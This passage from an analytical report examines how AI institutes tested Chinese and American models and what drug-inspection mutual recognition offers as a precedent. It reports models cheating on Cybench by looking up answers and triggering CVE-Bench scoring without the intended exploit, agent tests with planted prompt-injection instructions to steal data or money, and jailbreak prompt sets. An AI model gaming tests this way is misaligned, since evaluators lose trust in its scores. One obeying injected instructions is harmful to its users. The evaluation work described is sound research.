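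For tasks that need an agent, testers also supply a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see what happens. CAISI used the same simple agent from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, on most of these tasks. In a preliminary test of six DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models, the nonprofit evaluator METR adjusted its scaffold slightly for each model. Using identical scaffolds is easier to defend against a charge of favouritism. But a scaffold can suit one model better than another, in which case testers who use the same one for both have not made an equal effort to bring out each model's abilities. It's not obvious which approach is fairer, so it is probably best to report results from both.

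CAISI capped each attempt at 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and its total reading counts at 2%. A cap like this is harder on a model that needs to write a lot to make progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 still needs to write more than American models do.

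Raising the cap is a simple way to test whether it determines the result. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks, then tried 50 million on a larger set of tasks. Each Chinese model still matched the same closed models. CAISI could do the same and publish the result.

Internet access favoured American models. In November 2025 CAISI searched its own logs for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench puzzle by looking up the answer online, one for its predecessor o3 and none for DeepSeek's R1 models. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three cases could have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score, and GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 33.5 points. Cheating of this kind cannot explain most of that lead unless the search missed many cases.

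On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 and several OpenAI models triggered the scoring system without exploiting the intended flaw. METR's rule, which gives a score of zero to any run where the model cheated, would have lowered these models' scores. Every model that CAISI named as having cheated successfully was American, so its decision to publish this review suggests that it did not want only to flatter American models.

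### Safeguards on or off

When CAISI tested what Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do, it disabled their system-level safeguards (the filters a company runs around its model) but left in place the refusals trained into the models themselves. This is the right setting for measuring ability, but the public cannot buy the American models in this form.

The ranking can reverse when the filters are on. Fireworks AI, a company that sells access to open models, ran a hacking benchmark called CyberGym on open and closed models. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks* reports that V4 Pro reached the validation stage on 678 of 697 tasks and Opus 4.8 on only 70. Fireworks has an obvious interest in that comparison, and blocked requests don't measure how well Opus can hack. But this test is closer to the right one for someone asking which model an ordinary criminal could use tomorrow.

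CAISI switched the filters back on for its tests of misuse and hijacking. It compared American models with their filters against Chinese models without any, because people who download an open model run it without filters. Some of the difference in those results therefore comes from how a company releases its model. American open-weight models would have the same weakness, and a fair report on open models would compare gpt-oss with GLM-5.2.

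### What CAISI's protections rule out

CAISI took three precautions that bear on the charge that it tilted its evaluations. For one, it said it had "pre-committed" to the whole suite of benchmarks for the V4 evaluation, so it did not choose them after seeing the results. This rules out the crudest form of tilting, which is running thirty tests and publishing only the nine that look bad for the rival.

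It also matters who chose the suite and what they already knew. By May 2026 CAISI had known for months that Chinese models were weakest in hacking and software engineering. This doesn't show that it picked those domains for that reason, since a security agency would pick them anyway.

 

A commitment to a set of benchmarks convinces outsiders only if they can check it, for instance because the institute published a dated list before testing began. CAISI's commitment covered its suite as a whole, but its chart contrasting its results with DeepSeek's shows only the benchmarks from that suite on which V4 lagged.

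Held-out benchmarks guard against a different problem: a developer may have trained its model on the test questions, even by accident, in which case the score measures memory. Only a small circle has seen the tasks in PortBench, which CAISI built itself, or in the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, so high scores there are hard to fake. V4 scored 44% on PortBench and 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, and it's natural to suspect that it was trained on the public one.

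But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may simply be especially hard for smaller models. The GLM-5.2 result is better evidence against a developer's own account, because Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A sceptical government can't rerun a private test. A laboratory in Beijing can reproduce the mathematics scores, but it has to trust the PortBench scores, which account for much of the gap. The private tasks may also be less secret from American developers than from Chinese ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so the tasks left its servers only when it tested American models. There is no sign that any developer has exploited this. One remedy would be to let an institute from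 a third country hold a copy of the tasks and run them independently.

Finally, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had installed V4 correctly. For GLM-5.2 it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. This kind of check takes little effort and is valuable, because a badly configured model can lose ability without anyone noticing. However, these were all question-and-answer tests, which show little about whether the scaffold and token budget brought out the best in the model over a long hacking task, where V4 did badly. Reproducing a developer's score on an agent benchmark would be a stronger check. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

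DeepSeek's flattering account of its own model wasn't unusual. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independently verified scores and found that the self-reported scores were about 5 percentage points higher. It found no statistically significant difference in this gap between American and Chinese developers.

### Other estimates of the gap

If CAISI's choices had heavily skewed its results, its estimates should differ markedly from those of people with other interests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, also using item response theory. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. One useful difference from CAISI's method is that Epoch estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability, while CAISI assumes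 that all tasks do this equally well, according to scaling01.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks it chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | about 5 months |
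| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 is high but within Epoch's range. CAISI and the British institute both found that Opus 4.6 was the closest match to GLM-5.2's hacking ability on short tasks. This is the best evidence that CAISI's hacking tests are not badly skewed, although the two institutes work closely together and share software, so they may share blind spots.

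V4 is harder to judge. AISI matched it with Opus 4.5 on short tasks, which gives the five-month estimate. But on a simulated corporate network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4 and was not at the frontier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, looked at the same short-task results and placed V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (Clark, in *Import AI 465*), which would bring the estimate closer to CAISI's figure.

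Both results for Kimi K3 come from the same writer, scaling01, who attributes the difference to the Artificial Analysis index. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and does not account for how hard each benchmark is. The method of converting a score into months also matters. On Epoch's index, K3 was about five months behind when compared with the nearest American models and about six when compared with a trend line through all the frontier models.

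Other sources give the gap in percent, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). SPAR Research found gaps of 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric. A gap of 3% and a gap of several months can describe the same two models, because scores on an easy test bunch together near the top.

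The sources disagree about whether Chinese and open-weight models are catching up or falling behind. After the V4 report, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described Chinese models as losing ground. About ten weeks later, UK AISI reported that open-weight models, the strongest of which were Chinese, were catching up in hacking. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag for open models grew from three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026.

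## What happens when several institutes test together

Institutes that disagree about a model can run the same test on it and compare results. The Network has held three such joint exercises to find out why careful testers get different answers. Britain and the United States have gone further on their own and published joint findings about particular models.

### Three institutes and one American model

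In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They chose public benchmarks unrelated to dangerous capabilities. One was a set of school mathematics problems, and another was a reading test with some unanswerable questions, which shows whether a model makes answers up. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The teams suspected that the mathematics and reading tests were too easy for the model, but they were studying the testing process rather than the model.

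In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that Singapore scored a model at 89.9% on a mathematics test, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The scores differed even though all three teams put eight worked examples in their prompts, and two used the same eight. The teams then swapped code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software differed in how it extracted the model's final answer and in how much it let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate had fallen from about 10% to about 4%, so more than half of the errors it first attributed to the model came from the settings.

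On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time tuning their instructions and got 82.7%. Singapore got 77.5% and Britain 73.3% with basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, so the teams published all three scores with their settings.

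The model was American, and the American institute got the highest score from it on both tests. The published settings explain this well enough. But favouritism would also lead an institute to put extra effort into its home model, and because the exercise included only one model, nobody could check whether the Americans would have worked as hard on a French one.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, and members presented it in Paris in February 2025. One strand covered safeguards in different languages, and another covered hacking.

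For the language strand, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them in ten languages on Google's Gemma 2 and on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. An AI judge graded every reply, and then each institute's speakers graded the replies in their languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge rated the reply acceptable.

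Some differences came from law and custom. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so reproducing the poem was legal there. Two honest institutes could therefore grade the same reply differently. This should matter less for hacking tests, where graders check whether the model got into the machine.

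Members divided the work in the hacking strand sensibly. Britain's institute tested a French model, Mistral Large, on a benchmark that France had built and supplied, and on the public benchmark Cybench, using settings that members had discussed beforehand. Japan and South Korea translated tasks, and the United States and others helped with the analysis. The published summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no score from either benchmark.

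That summary also exists in two versions. The Paris text warns readers not to take the tests as showing whether a system is "unsafe or appropriate for release". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes text on the Singaporean institute's website instead has "safe or appropriate for release". The Singaporean version also lists chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where robust tests matter, while the Paris version mentions only cybersecurity. These are probably ordinary drafting changes, but neither text explains them.

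### Agents

The July 2025 exercise was the largest. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not on the list of participants.

In Singapore's strand, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained planted instructions to steal data or money. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and France contributed existing ones. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, where passing means handling the task safely.

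The human graders often disagreed, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked a doubtful case "not applicable". The pass rate here is the number of passes divided by all tasks, so marking a case "not applicable" lowers the model's score exactly as much as failing it. After feedback from the previous round, the organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid swaying the graders, who could still look them up.

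France and South Korea also ran their own variations. South Korea varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and found no significant effect. It also found that larger models were generally safer, though one did worse on fraud than a smaller model in the same family. The Korean team could not say whether the model or the AI judge caused this. The main safety findings did not include these variations.

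For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on a common baseline, and then each changed different settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model got worse as the temperature rose and the other hardly changed. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a stronger model would probably have found, but the faults may have made the scores too low. A single institute could easily have missed this, because a failure caused by a broken test machine looks much like any other in the totals.

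### No joint verdict on a member's own model

The Network does not appear to have published a joint verdict on the dangerous capabilities of a member's own frontier model. Members tested American and French models, but they disclosed less as the tests moved closer to real risks. In the pilot, which used school mathematics, they published Llama's name and scores. In the language exercise, they named both models but labelled the results "Model A" and "Model B". In the agent exercise, they withheld the names too.

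There were good reasons for the anonymity. The samples were small and most results came from a single run, which would have been a poor basis for judging a company's product. The aim was better methods, "not ranking models", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Anonymity probably also made it easier for governments to take part. But it means the Network has never had to publish findings unwelcome to one of its members, so nobody knows how it would cope with doing so.

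Anyone patient enough could at least check the language exercise by rerunning the tests and working out which model was which, because the prompts and both models' weights are public. Nobody can do that for the agent exercise without knowing what to run.

### What the July 2026 guidance asks for

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the common guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns many of these lessons into instructions for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who did not build the model. It builds on an earlier draft from NIST. Under this guidance, evaluators should decide before testing what they want to measure and why a given benchmark measures it.

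It treats fairness between models as two problems. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. If they want to know the most a model can do, a prompt that suits one model and not another "tells you little". Evaluators still have to choose between identical and tailored set-ups, and justify their choice.

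The most detailed rules cover elicitation. Evaluators should divide the test questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, roughly 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Otherwise they might keep adjusting until the model did well on the scored questions. They should also keep full logs and record which settings they tried and dropped, whether safeguards were on, who hosted the model, and which version they tested.

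The guidance does not address conflicts of interest or what institutes should do when they disagree. Its warnings about bias concern AI judges, which evaluators should check against human graders. It also does not cover the interpretation of results, where governments with different interests would be most likely to disagree. It leaves out safeguard testing and most of the special problems of testing agents, although much of its advice applies to them as well. According to AISI, members plan further guidance with particular attention to agents.

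The guidance's glossary defines preregistration as agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before the testers receive the model. This could protect against political pressure more than anything in the main text, because an institute that had published such a draft could not easily change the emphasis afterwards without someone noticing. The guidance calls preregistration best practice but does not include it among its steps.

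### Two American models in late 2024

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models together and to share research, access and staff. They published their first joint results, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November, and their results for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. In both cases the American institute helped to assess a leading model from its own country, alongside the British institute.

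MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" of the Claude model's biological, hacking, software and safety-related abilities. Splitting the work covers more ground for the same effort. But if only one institute tests an ability, readers must rely on that institute alone, and for biology MLex pointed only to American results.

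*Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's running list of its publications, shows no joint assessment of a particular model with the American centre between o1 and July 2026, nineteen months later, when the two assessed a Chinese model.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, the same day UK AISI announced the Network's guidance. The main conclusion of their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that K3 performs "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models".

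They used two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. It grades progress across 16 abilities, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a score of 32% does not mean the model fully exploited a third of the flaws. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

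The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited up to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
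| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two strongest |

K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from helping with exploit development and attacks. The institutes concluded from the completed run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone tells it to and gives it a foothold. They added that the simulation has a deliberate path to the end, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

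### What a sceptic would notice

The joint assessment doesn't name the American models, as Shen (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Readers cannot tell how many models are in the average or when their makers released them. This is odd, because both institutes name models when they publish alone. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists UK AISI's scores on expert-level tasks for GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The joint assessment doesn't explain why the models are unnamed.

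The institutes disclosed that, as in CAISI's own tests, they had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. The 76% is therefore much too high for an ordinary attacker, who would face those safeguards. K3's safeguards did not interfere.

K3's overall hacking score, which the institutes placed on the same scale as CAISI's other estimates, rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes disclosed this and gave K3 a wider margin of error. But that margin accounts for the small number of tasks, not for the possibility that browser exploits are K3's weak spot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's models, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests,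 so those outputs would contain little about exploits. This is speculation that the assessment doesn't test, but a model trained this way would have uneven abilities, which one benchmark could easily misjudge.

The institutes blamed the narrow selection on "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without saying more. The weights weren't out yet, so they probably could not run the model on their own machines, and they may not have wanted to send private tasks through somebody else's. They also didn't describe any prompts or tools chosen to suit K3. A few days earlier, AISI had acknowledged that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" other open models because its prompts and tools weren't tailored to them. The joint text has no such warning. K3 may also need more tokens than its rivals to make progress, in which case the 100-million-token limit would hurt its results more.

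Readers also can't tell which institute did what. The 2024 pilot listed a separate score from each institute, but the K3 results are a single set of numbers from "UK AISI / CAISI". The charts credit CAISI, and The Last Ones is a British simulation, so the institutes probably divided the work as they had in 2024. If so, nobody independently repeated any of the measurements, and the two names mean that each institute accepted the other's work.

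Neither government had a model of its own that a bad verdict on K3 could hurt. If the institutes underestimated K3, it would hurt Moonshot and make the American companies in the comparison look better. Britain had no model in the comparison, but it relied on those companies for early access to their models.

The order of the findings also matters. No model had completed The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did so in the spring, and Anthropic released that model only to selected partners. Three months later, a model whose maker was about to publish its weights also completed it. Someone defending a hospital network would probably regard this as the most important result, but it is missing from the list of main findings and appears near the end of the text. The gap between K3 and the American models comes first. TechInformed's headline was about the completed attack and the South China Morning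 Post's was about the gap, though both used the same set of numbers.

### In defence of the design

Most of these points are about presentation and detail, and the gap itself is hard to explain away. The pilot suggests that honest differences in set-up can change scores by about 6 points on one test and 9 on the other, while the gap on ExploitBench is 44 points. The comparison is loose because agents are more sensitive to their set-up than models answering questions, but a tester would have to handicap K3 badly to produce a gap that large.

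K3's failure to reach full code execution on any of the 41 flaws is also informative. If it could succeed on one flaw in ten, and the flaws were independent, it would have had only about a 1% chance of failing on all of them. The completion count is much weaker evidence, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is therefore the better guide to that test.

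Speed was also valuable because defenders needed a rough answer before the weights came out, after which nobody could recall the model. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and published it within a week of the release. Outsiders can check the 32% because ExploitBench is public, but they can't check the 76% without the names of the American models and versions of them that lack safeguards.

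This was also not the obvious result for a government looking for reasons to fear Chinese AI. Shen thought it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. Officials who wanted to reassure people about America's lead would have liked it better, so it is hard to identify a single American interest that it served.

### What each institute publishes alone

The two institutes' separate reports on GLM-5.2 include material that the joint text left out. Both state how many months GLM-5.2 lags behind named American models. UK AISI's report also describes the benefits of open models alongside the risks and warns that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

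K3's result looks different when compared with named models. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a security blog's summary of an earlier British evaluation. If the conditions were the same, K3's 17 steps put it just ahead of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, five months before K3. "Significantly below" and "five months behind" may both be accurate, but "five months behind" is more useful to defenders because it gives them a time frame for planning.

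UK AISI had promised to test K3 on the same basis as the other open models once the weights were out, but that autumn its list of publications still showed no separate result for K3. In December it published one for the successor, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, and that neither finished the hardest one. Because the model and the tests were different, this doesn't show that the July assessment was wrong. It does name the American model and give the date readers need to work out the lag.

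### What a second ally adds

Testing with a second institute helps catch mistakes. Singapore would have published a score more than 6 points too low in 2024 if it had worked alone, and the British and American logs helped it find out why. A partner with its own copy of the results also makes it harder for one government to change a number quietly, even if the two governments are close allies.

Joint testing gives less protection against a bias that the institutes share. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two institutes would tilt a result one time in five if it worked alone. If their motives were unrelated, both would tilt the same result only one time in 25, and when one tried to, the other would usually object. If they wanted the same answer, the joint result would still be tilted one time in five, and the second signature would make readers trust it more than they should. Britain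 and the United States fall between these cases, because they have different industries to promote but share intelligence and worry about the same Chinese models.

Britain's signature therefore adds little credibility to a claim that a Chinese model trails American ones, because a sceptic in Beijing would expect Britain to agree. It would add much more to a finding about an American model, since Britain has its own networks to defend and no reason of its own to flatter OpenAI. The two institutes last published a joint finding about an American model in December 2024, and Britain's dependence on American goodwill for access has become much more obvious since.

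A sceptic would learn more about a Chinese model from an institute whose government has less at stake in the contest between Washington and Beijing. Singapore's institute has the experience and the software. It could have run K3 on ExploitBench once the weights were released and published its score beside the Anglo-American one, as the three institutes did with Llama.

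## How medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections

A drug on sale in the United States may come from a factory in Ireland, India or China. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 4,743 factories subject to its inspection, 2,763 of them abroad. It can't inspect them all every year. In the 2019 financial year it made about 1,700 inspections, when its list had about 4,200 factories, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

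Many of the foreign factories already have a capable local regulator. Irish inspectors can easily reach an Irish plant and have legal power over its owner. But their government wants to keep the plant's jobs and exports, so American regulators have to decide whether to believe an Irish report that found no problems. A foreign government faces much the same decision when it reads a CAISI report on an American AI model, and medicines regulators have worked on the problem for far longer.

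Regulators and drug companies are open about the economic interest in mutual recognition agreements. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the European Union (EU), describes them as trade agreements in *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Drug companies on both sides of the Atlantic lobbied for one between the EU and the United States, partly because American and European inspectors could visit the same factory almost back to back.

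### Reliance and recognition

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance distinguishes reliance from recognition. A regulator that relies on another authority's assessment gives it "significant weight" in making its own decision and remains responsible for that decision. Recognition means accepting the other authority's decision without assessing the matter again. It usually requires binding law, and WHO says it should be based on evidence that the other authority's requirements are strict enough.

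Suppose French inspectors find a faulty air filter in a factory but conclude that the factory complies with the rules overall. An American regulator that relied on their report would accept that the filter was faulty but decide for itself whether the factory complies. One that recognised the French decision would accept that the factory complies.

Despite its name, the EU–US mutual recognition agreement is closer to reliance. The legal text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), requires each side to accept the other's inspection documents but defines acceptance as relying on "the factual findings". Each side still decides what to do about them. For example, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), a European statement of non-compliance means that the factory's products can no longer be sold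 in the EU, while an FDA warning letter is only an advisory notice.

### Reports with the useful parts removed

The EU and the United States first tried to rely on each other's drug factory inspections in 1998, when they signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex on the subject. They never fully implemented the annex, and from 2003 they shared inspection reports informally instead.

Emer Cooke, then EMA's head of international affairs, described the problems with this reliance in a 2014 FDAnews article, *EMA Official Details Obstacles to Reaching Mutual Reliance on GMP Inspections*. (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the rules that inspectors apply.) EMA had received 20 to 30 FDA reports since that January, but US law required the FDA to remove trade secrets first, which could make it hard for European officials to tell whether they could safely skip their own inspection.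 Some reports also left out the products EMA needed to know about, since FDA inspectors might visit a plant that made many products and ignore the two it sold only in Europe.

An honest inspection report can still be useless to a foreign regulator if it doesn't cover what that regulator needs to know. Similarly, the British and American assessment of the AI model Kimi K3 covered only hacking, so it doesn't help a government judge the risk from biological weapons.

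Congress had already partly addressed the redactions with a 2012 law that let the FDA share certain trade secrets with a foreign government without the company's consent, provided that the FDA certified that the government could protect them and obtained a written promise of confidentiality. Implementation was slow. In June 2016, *FDA and EMA Progressing Toward Mutual Recognition of GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2016) quoted Cooke as saying that the FDA had "just internally clarified those conditions". By 2023 the FDA had certified every EU government and could send their regulators inspection reports with the trade secrets left in.

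Medicines regulators restricted who could read an inspection report instead of cutting its text. AI institutes could do the same with private hacking tasks and full logs, although some developers can redact even what outside evaluators write. Sharing them this way would help partner institutes, but a government outside the arrangement would still see only the public version.

### Auditing the inspectors

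A regulator that can't recheck every factory can instead assess the authorities that do the inspections. EU law sets the main rules for drug factories, but each member state runs its own inspections with some discretion, so the FDA insisted on judging each national authority separately.

It began with audits the EU was already doing. Under the EU's Joint Audit Programme, inspectors from two member states examine the authority of a third, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* (2017). The auditors accompany the local inspectors on a real factory inspection and assess the authority against 78 indicators from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a body of more than 50 regulators that tries to make inspections alike worldwide.

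In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe the audits that European medicines inspectors carry out on each other. FDA staff observed one in Sweden that year and seven more in 2015, in Greece, Germany, Croatia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Italy and Hungary. An outside observer is useful because an inspector who audits a colleague one year may be audited by that colleague the next.

The FDA then made its own assessment from a package of documents. Each authority had to send:

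- the final audit report, with any corrections it had made as a result
- four of its inspection reports, including the one from the observed visit
- the training files of the inspectors who did those inspections
- its procedures for finalising a report
- a list of the factories in its territory
- a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, signed by a senior official.

Two FDA teams reviewed the packages and had 70 days for each once its translation was ready. They applied seven criteria, including legal power to inspect, enough resources, qualified inspectors, ethical handling of conflicts of interest and the means to act against bad products. A European authority didn't need to follow the same procedures as the FDA.

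None of the seven criteria directly addresses a government's wish to protect its drug industry. A questionnaire might reveal that an inspector owns shares in a drug company, but it is unlikely to reveal a ministry's interest in exports. The actual inspection reports are probably a better safeguard against a government's interest, because an experienced reader can see whether the inspectors looked hard and wrote down what they found.

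Of these items, AI institutes have most reason to copy the request for procedures on finalising reports, which lets a foreign regulator see how an inspector's draft becomes the official version. The Network has published nothing comparable.

### One authority at a time

The FDA accepted eight authorities when the agreement took effect on 1 November 2017. BioPharm International (2017) lists them as Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The EU had only the FDA to assess in return, and had finished that assessment in the summer.

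The others followed in small groups, with Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia last, on 11 July 2019, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The order partly reflects the timetable for audits and paperwork, so it doesn't show that Croatian inspectors were better than German ones.

The whole agreement on factories would have lapsed if the FDA had received all the paperwork on schedule and still not assessed every authority by 15 July 2019. This stopped the FDA from recognising the inspectorates it liked and leaving the others waiting indefinitely. It could still reject an authority, as long as it explained what the authority needed to fix. If the EU disputed an FDA assessment and a joint committee could not settle the matter, the EU could end the arrangement with three months' notice.

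Acceptance can also be partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that the agency's recognition of Malta excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. For Slovakia, it covers only factories that make a single chemically synthesised active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Both countries are on the list of recognised authorities, so someone who saw only the list would think the FDA trusted them as much as France.

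The agreement excludes some products, including human blood, tissues and organs, and advanced therapies such as gene treatments. The two sides were supposed to consider adding human vaccines by July 2022, but vaccines were still excluded in June 2026. The agreement began covering veterinary medicines in 2023, with 16 national authorities, and the FDA finished assessing the other authorities only on 29 May 2026.

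Whether one regulator can rely on another's inspections depends on legal membership as well as competence. When Britain left the EU, its medicines regulator needed a new agreement with the United States, which took effect on 1 January 2021, even though the FDA had accepted the regulator more than three years earlier.

### What the regulators kept for themselves

When the FDA wants to know about a plant in Ireland, for example, it normally asks the Irish authority, which has 30 days to send its report. If the report leaves a doubt, the FDA can request a new inspection and specify the issues to examine. The Irish authority then has 15 days to say whether it will do the inspection. If it declines, the FDA can inspect the plant itself, and the Irish authority may join.

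The FDA may also refuse a single report, for instance if it contains inconsistencies or defective products have turned up on the market. It has to give reasons, and the Irish regulator would normally answer with help from someone who was on the inspection team. This lets one regulator question a finding without accusing the other of bad faith or putting the rest of the arrangement at risk.

Each side may also take the stronger step of suspending an authority if it gives written reasons. The authority's earlier reports normally still count, but new ones don't until the two sides lift the suspension or a new assessment succeeds. Each recognised European authority must also undergo an audit every five to six years, which the FDA may observe. *Global Partnerships Yield Greater Efficiencies and Faster Access to Critical Medicines*, an article by Miller, an FDA official, describes these regular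 reassessments as part of the system.

Above all, both sides kept the right to inspect factories in each other's territory. They expect to use it rarely and must give written notice. But an authority tempted to go easy on a domestic company knows that a foreign inspector could visit the same plant, and that a missed fault might then put its own recognition at risk.

The FDA uses its right to inspect in the EU despite the mutual recognition agreement (MRA). *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?* counts 169 FDA drug inspections there in the 2022 financial year. Some would have been necessary even if the FDA had relied fully on European inspections, because it regulates sunscreens and anti-cavity toothpastes as drugs, while the EU treats them as cosmetics.

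The agreement mainly covers routine inspections of products already on the market. Before approving a new drug, the FDA wants to check the factory against the company's application. It has said it would share that work only after each side thoroughly understood the other's programme. The two sides agreed in December 2019 to plan for this, but the work stopped, according to *Despite MRA*.

### Factories in third countries

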